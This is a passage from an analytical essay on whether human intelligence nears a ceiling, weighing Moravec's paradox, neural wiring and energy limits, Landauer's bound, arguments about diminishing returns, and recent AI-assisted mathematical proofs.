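Machines may be worse at movement simply because they have had less to learn from. People have put trillions of words on the internet, but nobody has recorded how hard to grip a wet plate. Figure's trial is a good test of this explanation. The company trained two models that differed only in whether they had first learned from Index, its collection of recordings of people doing ordinary activities. The model without Index completed 9 percent of trials, and the model with it completed 56 percent. Figure ran the comparison itself, but a gap that large is hard to explain by anything other than the data. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that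 the company plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores.

The same project also shows how little data a child needs. Tencent Tech reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours, which Index would collect in under eight hours. Yet a four-year-old can easily pick up toys in an unfamiliar house. Part of the reason is that children handle things themselves and feel the results, which film can't capture. But children's ability to learn from so little data also fits Erdil's view that evolution gave us very good ways of learning to see and move.

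Children also learn language from little data. A child hears fewer than 100 million words before adolescence, while language models train on trillions. If learning from little data is a sign of long optimization, language should be ancient, but it isn't. Either language uses older brain mechanisms or human brains learn efficiently in general. Both explanations weaken the contrast between old and new abilities.

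### Automatic checking

A program can play millions of chess games against itself and receive the result of each. A computer can also check a formal proof or run a piece of code. But Narayanan points out that no machine can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately.

Ease of simulation explains why robots could do acrobatics before they could fold towels well, which evolutionary age doesn't. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, reported that robots could already dance and perform acrobatics, and that the biggest challenge was doing even a simple task in a new setting or with new objects. Animals have walked on land for over 350 million years, while towels are a recent invention, so folding should have come first if older abilities were harder to engineer. But a simulator can easily detect when a robot has fallen over, whereas cloth is much harder to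 simulate well.

Folding a towel and solving an equation both rely on much older traits. A defender of Moravec could call towel folding ancient because it uses eyes and hands that are tens of millions of years old, but by that standard reasoning is ancient too, which leaves no recent ability for comparison.

However, neither scarce data nor missing feedback easily explains the simple visual errors about coffee mugs, because the internet is full of photographs and a computer can check a count. Captions may be part of the problem, since people who post a picture of mugs rarely mention which ones are steaming. Even so, these errors are probably the best remaining evidence for Moravec's explanation.

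### Which tasks people notice

Narayanan's main criticism is that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers find neither group very interesting, so they talk about the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

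Discussing only some tasks can create a correlation that is absent from the full set. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. Difficulty for people is then uncorrelated with difficulty for machines. If researchers discuss all 200 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, but only 10 from each of the two less interesting groups, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is −0.82.

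The criticism refutes the popular version of the paradox, that whatever is hard for us is easy for computers. It is weaker against Moravec's original claim, which was specifically about perception and movement. Selective attention can explain why people talk about tasks that are easy for humans and hard for machines, but not why so many of those tasks involve seeing and handling things.

### Chess, language and speech

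Cases where evolutionary age and data lead to different predictions are more informative than the usual examples. The dates below are approximate and mark when machines reached roughly human level on standard tests or, for walking, became reliable outside the laboratory.

| Ability | Age in evolution | What machines had to learn from | When machines caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | None (a game about 1,500 years old) | Exact rules and a clear winner | 1997 |
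| Naming objects in photographs | Hundreds of millions of years | Over a million labeled photographs | 2015 |
| Transcribing speech | Hearing is ancient, speech recent | Thousands of hours of transcribed speech | 2016–2017 |
| Walking on rough ground | Hundreds of millions of years | Simulated practice with automatic scoring | Early 2020s |
| Fluent conversation | Probably a few hundred thousand years | Trillions of words | Early 2020s |
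| Chores in unfamiliar homes | Hands are old, chores recent | Few recordings until recently | Not yet |

Chess fits both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Language is harder to reconcile with Moravec's explanation. It is among the newest human abilities, but machines could not hold an ordinary conversation until more than thirty years after *Mind Children*. Erdil replies that fluent chatbots still came before household robots, as we would expect from the ages of the abilities. But machines learned to name objects in photographs before they learned to converse, and vision is at least a thousand times older than language. The order is better explained by when enough examples, and computers fast enough to use them, became available.

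Speech recognition shows that the evolutionary age of an ability can be hard to determine. In 1975 Patricia Kuhl and James Miller trained chinchillas to tell "da" from "ta", and the animals placed the boundary between the two sounds about where English speakers do. So understanding speech relies partly on hearing that we share with rodents, and partly on grammar and vocabulary, which rodents lack. In 2016 a team at Microsoft reported a system that transcribed recorded telephone calls with about 6 percent of the words wrong, no worse than professional transcribers. Moravec's explanation predicts that machines would succeed at speech recognition early if we count it as a new ability, but late if we count it as an old one because it depends on hearing.

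The table can't prove much, because it covers only six abilities and there was some freedom in choosing the dates. But the availability of data and feedback fits the order better than evolutionary age does.

### How much the paradox shows

Moravec's paradox is weak evidence about which human abilities evolution optimized. The slow progress of robots makes it somewhat more likely that selection refined movement more than reasoning, but the shortage of data would slow progress anyway. Reasoning's short history and the small populations in which it evolved are stronger evidence that it has had less refinement.

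Computers outperform every person at arithmetic and chess, so human performance at these tasks can't be the limit for every kind of mind. This argument doesn't depend on Moravec's paradox, because it holds however well machines handle physical tasks such as folding towels. But it doesn't show that a brain made of neurons could match the computers, which may win through speed that no neuron can reach.

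Computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. Narayanan notes that people stopped citing it after deep learning made machines much better at recognizing objects around 2012. The main ideas behind deep learning mostly dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book, but they needed faster chips. Robotics could also stop being an example. If robots become reliable in strangers' homes after a few more years of training on filmed chores, we should conclude that they were slow to master movement mainly because they lacked data. If they stay clumsy after learning from thousands of times as much experience as a child has, Moravec's explanation will be more plausible than it is now.

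A fairer test would give machines and children the same amount of experience. Researchers could train one model on what a child sees and does in the first few years of life, and another on the words and problems a student encounters, then compare each model with a person who had the same experience. If evolution refined perception and movement much more than reasoning, the first model should fall further behind the person than the second does.

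## Limits on what neurons can compute

Computers beat people at chess and arithmetic partly because no neuron can match their speed. An engineer limited to neurons might still be able to design a much better brain than ours, or might find that ours is already about as good as a brain made of neurons can be.

Neurons can support at least somewhat more intelligence than the average person has, since the smartest people's brains are made of the same kinds of cell as everyone else's. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes a 2009 study by Martijn van den Heuvel's group, which found that people whose brain areas communicate through fewer intermediate areas tend to have higher IQs. It is harder to say how far such improvements could go.

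### Long wires and slow signals

A neuron sends electrical pulses along a fiber called an axon. Gray matter contains the neurons' bodies, thin local axons and most of the connections between neurons (synapses). White matter consists mostly of long axons, many insulated with a fatty coating called myelin. In *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick put typical pulse speeds at 10 meters per second for small insulated axons and 1 meter per second for bare ones. They estimated that a signal takes 10 to 20 milliseconds to cross the brain at those speeds.

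Faster axons take up more room. Chklovskii and Stepanyants write in *Branching Law for Axons* that signal speed is proportional to width in an insulated axon and to the square root of width in a bare one. Doubling the speed therefore requires four times the cross-sectional area in an insulated axon and 16 times in a bare one.

Suppose a brain becomes twice as wide in every direction, with eight times as much gray matter and eight times as many long axons, each twice as long. Its white matter then needs 16 times its old volume. If white matter filled a third of the brain before, it now fills half. If signals must also cross the larger brain as quickly as before, every long axon has to be twice as thick, and white matter needs 64 times its old volume. It would then fill 80 percent of the brain and push the gray matter so far apart that the axons would have to be even longer.

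Real brains compromise between wiring volume, delay and connectivity. Laughlin and Sejnowski's figures for 59 mammal species, in *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (2003), show that eight times as much gray matter goes with about 13 times as much white matter. *Towards comparative theoretical neuroanatomy of the cerebral cortex* explains that bigger brains have slightly longer delays and slightly lower connectivity. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* likewise reports that larger-brained primates, including humans, have fewer long-range connections for their size and longer communication paths.

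Longer delays are a serious problem for an animal dodging a predator, but they matter less for someone planning a journey. Even if a larger brain took twice as long for each step of a thought, it might still solve problems that a smaller brain could not.

A brain could also shorten its delays by using thinner axons and packing its neurons closer together, but thinner axons carry signals more slowly. Laughlin and Sejnowski describe an analysis in which local delays are shortest when wiring fills about 60 percent of gray matter. Wiring fills roughly that much in real brains, so evolution seems to have solved this problem well.

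### How thin an axon can be

Axons carry pulses by opening ion channels, proteins that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. Heat sometimes opens a channel at the wrong moment. This hardly affects a wide axon, which has many channels, but in a very thin one a single channel can set off a false pulse.

According to *Axon size matters*, Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin found in a 2005 model that false pulses become exponentially more frequent as axons get thinner. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) reports that false pulses disrupt communication in axons thinner than 0.08 to 0.1 micrometers.

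Local axons in the cortex are about 0.3 micrometers wide on average, so most are not at this limit. An axon a third as wide would have a ninth of the cross-sectional area, but it would be slower and much less reliable. Axons lose information even well above the limit. In Faisal and Laughlin's simulation of an axon 0.2 micrometers wide, false pulses appeared about once a second, and random variation in the timing of real pulses grew as they traveled. Each pulse carried about 3.5 bits of information at the start of the axon, but only 2.6 after traveling 2 millimeters.

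Adding channels reduces the noise but takes more energy. Laughlin and Sejnowski calculate that doubling the strength of a signal relative to the noise takes four times as many channels and four times as much energy. The energy supply in the human cortex already limits each neuron to less than one pulse per second on average. Shrinking whole neurons causes a similar problem. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* reports that very small cells fire at random and seem to lack room for the mitochondria needed to power them.

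Better ion channels might not help much either. In *Thermal fluctuations set fundamental limits on ion channel function*, Betancourt and Machta (2026) calculated how quickly a channel could detect a 10-millivolt change despite the random movement of nearby ions. The shortest possible time is between 0.1 and 10 microseconds, depending on the channel's width. Real channels respond in roughly 10 to 100 microseconds, which Betancourt and Machta put within a factor of ten of the limit. They could not rule out a different kind of sensor less sensitive to this noise.

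The channel may therefore work close to a physical limit, as the eye's rods do. This makes large improvements in the basic signaling machinery unlikely, but a brain could still have more neurons or better connections between them.

### Models of the largest useful brain

Cochrane and colleagues combined several of these constraints and concluded that the human brain is at or near the limit for a system made of neurons. They put its maximum effective diameter at 10 to 20 centimeters.

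Cooling did not set this limit. By one estimate, heat alone would allow a brain at least ten times as wide as ours. Blood vessels are a tighter constraint, because the share of the brain they occupy doubles whenever its width doubles. They now take up about a fourteenth of the brain, so they would fill slightly more than half of one eight times as wide. That would still leave room for about 250 times as much brain tissue as we have.

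Signal speed sets the much lower limit. If axons are thick enough to carry signals twice as fast, the brain has four times the volume and signals travel 1.6 times as far. The brain then works only about 25 percent faster, or 15 percent after allowing for the extra blood vessels. Cochrane and colleagues calculated that performance would fall at eight times the original volume.

This is a good argument against thickening the axons of an existing brain, but a much weaker one against adding neurons, because the basic calculation holds their number fixed. Cochrane and colleagues define intelligence largely by how much memory a brain can search in a given time. A brain with axons of ordinary width but four times as many synapses could search four times as much memory in 1.6 times as long, so by their definition it would be about 2.5 times as intelligent. The extra white matter would reduce that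 gain but probably not eliminate it. The definition leaves out how well the brain chooses what to search, which could matter more than speed.

Even the proposed maximum brain size, a sphere 20 centimeters across, would allow considerable growth. Its volume is about 4,200 ml, three times that of the average human brain.

Hofman (2014) reached a similar figure in *Evolution of the human brain*, arguing that processing capacity would peak at a brain volume of about 3,500 ml and that larger brains would be less efficient. If white matter kept increasing as it does from monkeys to humans, it would fill about half of a 3,000 ml brain, compared with about a third of ours. A brain more than twice the size of ours would therefore have only about 70 percent more room for everything else.

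A peak at two to three times our brain size doesn't fit well with Hofman's conclusion that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. Average brain size rose by only about 40 percent from *Homo erectus* to living people. The peak is an extrapolation, since no living primate has a brain larger than ours. Laughlin told Scientific American that he doubts brain function has a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead, a view that fits these models better.

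### What other animals' brains show

Elephants and many whales have brains several times the size of ours, so mammals can feed, cool and supply blood to much larger brains, at least in very large bodies. But the neurons in these brains are bigger and further apart than ours, so signals take longer to travel between them.

Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported in 2014 that an African elephant's brain has 257 billion neurons, about three times as many as a human's. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cortex has only 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in ours. The same year, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, roughly twice as many as a human has. Nobody knows how intelligent pilot whales are, but their brains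 show that a mammal can grow far more cortical neurons than we have.

Primates pack their neurons unusually densely. Jon Kaas and colleagues found that most cortical neurons are hardly larger in primate species with bigger brains, Scientific American reports. A primate species with twice the brain mass of another therefore has roughly twice as many neurons, whereas a rodent species with twice the brain mass of another has only about 60 percent more. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

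Parrot and songbird brains are about twice as dense in neurons as primate brains, and bird neurons may also need less energy. Kaya von Eugen and colleagues reported in 2022 that a pigeon's neurons use about a third as much glucose as the average mammal's. If those figures held at human size, a brain with twice as many neurons as ours could run on less energy. They may not hold, because even a large parrot's brain weighs only about 20 grams and its axons are short. Still, birds are good evidence that the human brain is not as dense or energy-efficient as neurons permit.

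Honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains, but Gerhard Roth told Scientific American that their circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation have the same basic arrangement. This is a reason to expect less from new designs, because evolution may have already found the best circuit for each task. The similarity could also arise because similar cells tend to produce similar circuits. Neither explanation rules out a brain with more of these circuits.

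### The energy needed to erase a bit

The most general limit on computing comes from thermodynamics. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much energy as heat:

E = k_B T ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the absolute temperature. Before the erasure the bit could be in either of two states, and afterward it can be in only one, so the surroundings have to become more disordered to make up the difference. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is

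1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The brain's 20 watts could therefore power about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second. In a summary for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimates that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ pulses reach synapses each second. The brain thus uses enough energy per pulse to erase between 7 million and 700 million bits.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert accepted this kind of calculation as a rough upper bound on the number of bits the brain could erase. A rigorous version would be a large research project, partly because the brain constantly takes in new information and performs many computations at once. Wolpert expected neurons to be far from the limit, since a neuron uses a lot of machinery to send a single bit along an axon. Some biological processes come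 much closer. Wolpert and colleagues had calculated that ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions, use about a hundred times Landauer's minimum.

Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, also estimated that a neuron's computation uses about 100 million times the theoretical minimum energy. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) reports that the brain uses only 1.26 times the minimum. But it assumes that the brain performs 6 × 10¹⁸ high-precision operations per second and erases 128 bits in each. That rate is thousands of times Carlsmith's highest estimate for synaptic events, so the low ratio comes mostly from this assumption.

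### The dispute over brain efficiency

Yudkowsky claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, responded that comparisons with Landauer's minimum make the brain look far less efficient than it is. An online reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, sets out Cannell's case and disputes it.

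Part of Cannell's argument is that a synapse does more than flip a bit, because it multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of a connection. It represents these quantities with varying numbers of ions rather than exact digits, and random variation in those numbers means that greater precision takes more energy. Cannell estimates that multiplying this way to 8-bit precision takes at least 6,000 electronvolts, or about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Reliability also requires more energy, because heat easily flips a bit stored with very little energy.

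Cannell also argues that wiring uses more energy than computation. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* quotes his premise that every computer consists of smaller computing elements, the smallest a few nanometers across. On this view, a wire is a long chain of such elements, and a signal uses energy at each element.

According to the reply, a device that erases a bit can in principle recover all the energy used to store it above Landauer's minimum, however reliable the bit was. Physics also doesn't require multiplication to use noisy quantities of ions. A digital device could multiply two 8-bit numbers with as little as about 0.32 electronvolts of energy.

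| Event | Energy in joules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at body temperature | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Digital 8-bit multiplication, theoretical minimum | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Analog 8-bit multiplication, Cannell's minimum | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| The brain's energy use per synaptic event | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹² |

Thermodynamics sets no minimum on the energy wiring uses, because moving a bit doesn't erase it. The reply gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Light and superconducting wires can also carry signals with very little loss, though Cannell considers both impractical for the short connections that make up most of a computer.

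Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, which turn the energy of each operation into heat, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. With that restriction, much of his argument still holds. His minimum for a synapse implies that the brain uses 20 to 2,000 times as much energy as it must, before counting any wiring, and wiring uses a great deal of energy. In the 2021 version of their study, Levy and Calvert estimated that the human cortex spends 35 times as much energy on communication as on computation. Chips have the same problem, and *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites a case in which fetching two numbers from memory takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them.

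The claim that the brain is close to thermodynamic limits is unsupported. Cannell's bound on wiring applies to devices people know how to build, and a new kind of device could beat it. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) concludes that certain physical networks could in principle produce answers without using any energy if they worked extremely slowly, though storing what they learned would still take a little. An animal that has to react within a second could not work that slowly, but the result shows how far practical limits can be from fundamental ones.

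Cannell's figures also describe the energy needed for the operations the brain performs, but the same thinking might be possible with fewer operations. If a better method could solve the same problem with a thousandth as many multiplications, a brain that performed each multiplication with perfect energy efficiency would still waste most of its energy.

### Efficiency and total power

Even if Cannell were right that nothing could do the brain's work on much less than 20 watts, a mind could still compute more by using more power. At the brain's efficiency, 20 kilowatts would support a thousand times as much computation. That much electricity costs $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, but an animal would have to eat over 400,000 kilocalories a day to supply the same power, as much as about 200 people need.

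A thousand times as much computation wouldn't make a mind a thousand times as intelligent, just as a thousand ordinary chess players working together might not beat a grandmaster. A system of neurons that did that much computation would be about ten times as wide as a human brain, and signals would take 100 to 200 milliseconds to cross it. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V* (2018) cites a hypothesis that slow axons prevent a single thinking system made of neurons from growing much beyond the size of the human cortex. Slow signaling is a more plausible ceiling for brains than any limit on energy, but it would not apply to a machine whose parts communicate at close to the speed of light.

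## Whether minds of any kind have a ceiling near the human level

Faster signals and more power would be of little use to a machine if thought had a limit near the human level. One reason to doubt such a limit is that culture changes much faster than genes, so the first species intelligent enough to start a civilization would have started one before evolving much further. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom concluded that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", not the smartest possible species.

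### The threshold argument

From *Homo habilis* to late Ice Age *Homo sapiens*, average brain size rose by about 890 ml in 70,000 generations. At that rate, it would have risen by only 6 ml in the 12,000 years since farming began. A species that had just become able to farm would therefore build cities and computers with almost the same brain it started with. Its intelligence would be close to the minimum needed for civilization, which is unlikely to also be the maximum possible for any mind.

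In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) makes a similar argument about abilities such as language and abstract thought. He accepts that humans crossed important thresholds that other apes did not, but is "extremely skeptical that all the big thresholds are already in our past".

The calculation assumes that intelligence was still rising when farming began. But human brains were already within today's size range 300,000 years ago. If intelligence leveled off then too, people capable of farming may have lived as foragers for more than 280,000 years, and humans could be well above the minimum.

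### Why farming came so late

Climate is the usual explanation for why farming began when it did. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming was impossible during the last ice age, because the climate was dry and unstable and plants grew poorly with so little carbon dioxide in the air. Within a few thousand years of the ice age's end, people in the Near East, China, New Guinea and Mexico had begun growing crops independently. Populations on separate continents are unlikely to have evolved the necessary intelligence at about the same time, but the change in climate affected them all.

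Archaeologists have also found no sign of farming from an earlier warm period, about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago. The online essay *How minimal is our intelligence?* attributes this to diet. It argues that people depended on fish for a fatty acid that growing brains need, so they could not live far from African lakes and rivers until a genetic change about 80,000 years ago let their bodies make the acid from other foods. However, *Homo sapiens* fossils from the Skhul and Qafzeh caves in Israel are roughly 90,000 to 120,000 years old, so some people had already reached the region where farming later began.

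Small populations and a lack of accumulated skills are more plausible reasons. Farming takes many inventions besides planting seeds. The essay describes how grain storage improved from crude stone pits in 9500 BCE to buildings that, by 6000 BCE, could keep 80 tons of wheat in good condition for at least four years. A small, scattered population has fewer inventors and loses skills more easily. Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that Tasmanians lost several complex tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia, because too few people remained to preserve the skills. Krist Vaesen and colleagues replied in 2016 that the evidence linking population size to complex technology is weak.

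The brain may also have changed. Braincases kept changing shape until about 35,000 years ago, so people in the earlier warm period may have lacked some ability that farming requires. In that case, Bostrom could be right that humans are close to the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilization. But if intelligence did not change for 300,000 years, we can't infer from the timing of civilization whether intelligence had reached a ceiling or a compromise with the need for food and safe births.

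Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), also starts from the speed of culture but argues that once shared ideas hold large societies together, natural selection no longer acts on intelligence, so no species anywhere can evolve much beyond the human level. However, selection on intelligence continues as long as heritable differences in it affect how many children people have. In West Eurasia, genetic variants linked to higher test scores kept spreading for thousands of years after farming began. Miles's ceiling would also apply only to minds that evolve, not to minds that engineers build.

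### Hard problems and unpredictable systems

Some problems become unmanageable for any computer as they grow. A salesman planning a round trip through 20 towns has about 60 quadrillion possible routes, and adding one more town multiplies that number by 20. A computer that checked every route would have to be 20 times as fast to handle the extra town in the same time. Most computer scientists believe that no method can find the shortest route quickly in every case.

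Such limits apply to every mind, but they don't put the ceiling anywhere near the human level. In 2006, researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. Their method ruled out huge groups of routes without checking each one. A slightly longer route would have been good enough for most practical purposes.

Chaotic systems set a different kind of limit, because small errors in measuring them grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only 20 days. The real gain is smaller, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster. Edward Lorenz calculated in 1969 that nobody could forecast the details of the weather more than about two to three weeks ahead, however good the measurements.

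A superintelligent forecaster would face the same limit. But people without computers could forecast only a day or two ahead, while modern computer forecasts are useful for more than a week, so unaided humans were far from that limit. The limit for predicting the planets' orbits is tens of millions of years. These limits depend on the system, not on who is studying it, and a mind can still design a roof to survive storms it can't predict.

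### Diminishing returns to thought

Each extra unit of thinking might achieve less than the last, even when a problem is solvable. Yudkowsky presents this argument before disputing it. Suppose the benefit of *w* units of mental work is only log(*w*), and an AI uses that benefit to improve itself. With natural logarithms, a million units of work bring a benefit of 13.8. Adding those 13.8 units to the million raises the benefit by only about 0.00001. On this view, even millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one.

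Small gains can still be decisive in competition. If each doubling of a chess program's speed adds 60 points to its rating, which is roughly realistic over part of the range, the rating grows only in proportion to the logarithm of speed. A program a thousand times as fast would still be rated about 600 points higher, enough to score 97 percent in a match against the slower version.

Yudkowsky also argues that evolution shows no sign of steeply diminishing returns. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the one from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took about 1.8 million. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the second step should have taken far longer. But Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody can measure how much intelligence rose in each step, and that selection for intelligence may have grown stronger.

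A better argument starts from the brain's energy use. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20 percent. If further thinking were worth little, selection would keep the saving and shrink the brain. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that more thinking still brought worthwhile benefits. He accepts that, by the same reasoning, the apparent recent fall in brain size could mean those benefits had leveled off. But these are benefits to fitness. Von Neumann transformed several sciences and had only one child, which illustrates how fitness may have little to do with what a mind can discover.

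Perhaps an advance as large as the one from apes to humans can happen only once. Bostrom attributes that advance to relatively minor changes in brain size and organization, which let people think abstractly and accumulate knowledge over generations. If most of the benefit came from starting to accumulate knowledge, a further improvement in the brain might not bring a comparable gain. Going from sharing none of what everyone learns to sharing 1 percent could matter more than going from sharing 1 percent to sharing 99 percent.

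Yudkowsky replies that the printing press came long after speech and writing, yet seems to have brought larger gains than either. Minds that could copy their skills directly into one another might gain even more. He admits that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute such claims. But even if the advance from apes to humans cannot be repeated, a smaller one could still produce a mind that outperforms every human.

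### Whether humans can understand everything

The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans can already understand anything that any mind can understand. With enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that another computer can run. Deutsch thinks people are universal in a similar way, because they can create new explanations without limit. If he is right, a machine might think faster and remember more than people do, but it could not understand an explanation that humans could never understand.

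Yudkowsky criticizes a similar idea from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*. In his example, an immortal person who cannot understand linear algebra but can follow simple rules is given unlimited paper. That person could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person running the simulation still wouldn't. Being able to carry out any computation therefore doesn't guarantee being able to understand it.

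Deutsch could answer that the person might eventually work out what the simulation was doing and learn from it. That may be true, but it is a claim about human creativity that the universality of computers doesn't prove. Even if Deutsch is right, speed would make a large practical difference. A mind a thousand times as fast as ours could do a thousand years of human thinking in a year, and people who could understand its conclusions might not live long enough to reach them on their own.

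The philosopher Colin McGinn reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, seem unable to form the concept of an electron. McGinn thinks some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that humans are cognitively closed to it. Introspection shows us our experiences but not the brain, and studying the brain shows us only tissue and signals.

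Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys don't even understand questions about electrons, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. The difference is real, but being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand the answer. McGinn's claim is also hard to test, since nobody can point to a truth and show that no human could ever grasp it. Our failure to solve a problem so far is weak evidence that we never could, because people have often solved old problems by inventing new concepts.

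If McGinn is right, humans have a ceiling that other kinds of mind might not share. Deutsch's view implies that no mind can understand anything that humans could not in principle understand, but a machine could still do far more in practice.

### Which ancestral limits a machine would escape

Many of the limits on our ancestors came from having to grow a brain inside a body, raise it from infancy and lose it at death.

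| Limit on our ancestors | Position of an engineered mind |
|---|---|
| The brain runs on food | It can use thousands of times as much power if someone pays for it |
| The newborn's head has to fit through the pelvis | It can fill a building |
| Axons carry signals at about 1 to 10 meters per second in much of the brain | Optical fiber carries signals at about 200,000 kilometers per second |
| People die after a few decades of work | It has no fixed lifespan |
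| Each child has to learn almost everything again | A copy starts with everything the original learned |
| Nobody can edit a finished mind directly | Engineers can change its code or train it further |

A signal takes about 15 milliseconds to cross a brain, and in that time a signal in optical fiber travels 3,000 kilometers. A machine can also carry out far more steps in sequence. Neurons can fire only about a hundred times per second, so recognizing something within a second can take at most about a hundred successive steps. Yudkowsky calculates that humans talking nonstop for 150,000 years, at one statement every five seconds, would have made about a trillion statements. An ordinary computer processor from 2013 could carry out a hundred times as many sequential steps in a day.

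Copying may matter as much as speed. Training a human scientist takes more than 20 years, and every new scientist has to start from the beginning. Once an artificial mind has learned a subject, its owner can run a thousand copies that know it equally well. Editing a mind is harder than copying it, because engineers often can't predict how changing one ability will affect others, but they can test a change and discard it if it does harm.

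Machines would still face other limits. They would need power, and their parts would have to wait for signals from one another. A processor that takes three billion steps per second finishes a step before a signal in fiber has traveled 7 centimeters, so it would complete many steps while a signal crossed a room. Machines also need data to learn from, and a shortage of recordings of physical work has held back robots.

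Experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. Suppose thinking takes up a share *p* of a research project, and the rest is waiting for results. If thinking becomes *k* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/k)

If thinking becomes *k* = 1,000 times faster, a project that is half thinking goes only about twice as fast, while one that is 90 percent thinking goes about ten times as fast.

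Yudkowsky gives particle physics and astronomy as examples of fields that have to wait for expensive instruments. But most laboratories close at night, which suggests that their progress depends more on researchers' time than on equipment. A more intelligent scientist might also learn more from each experiment and need fewer.

Medicine has a harder version of this problem. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) point out in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that clinical trials take years because of regulations and the need to protect patients. They add that the next question is whether drug testing could become faster, perhaps with computer simulations. These delays limit how quickly any mind can learn certain facts, but not how well it can reason about the facts it has.

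### What machines had proved by December 2026

In November 2026, a mathematician and an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. It limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. One consequence is that a standard formula, which estimates how many primes lie below a large number *x*, is never wrong by more than

√x × ln(x) / (8π)

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and this bound allows an error of only about 1.1 million.

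*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic found with its model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting with a simpler mathematical setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

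Nobody has yet written a version of the proof that people can easily read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the Lean code at one line every five seconds would take about 12 years of full-time work. The obstacle here is human time and memory. The proof's length doesn't show that it contains an idea people can't understand, and a shorter explanation may still exist.

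Williams also reports two solutions to the Navier-Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow. OpenAI released one in September 2026, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof.

The Riemann proof rules out a ceiling at the level of the best unaided mathematicians, at least for finding proofs. A person and a model working together found what experts had failed to find for 167 years, though this doesn't show how far the model could have gone alone. People might eventually have found a proof without a model, so the result doesn't refute Deutsch. But what people could do with unlimited time doesn't limit a machine in practice. Chess programs also kept getting stronger after one beat the world champion in 1997.

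### Tasks without a clear answer

Success in mathematics may not carry over to work that is harder to check. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

Their evidence includes an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI research papers. For each paper, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors graded the results as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

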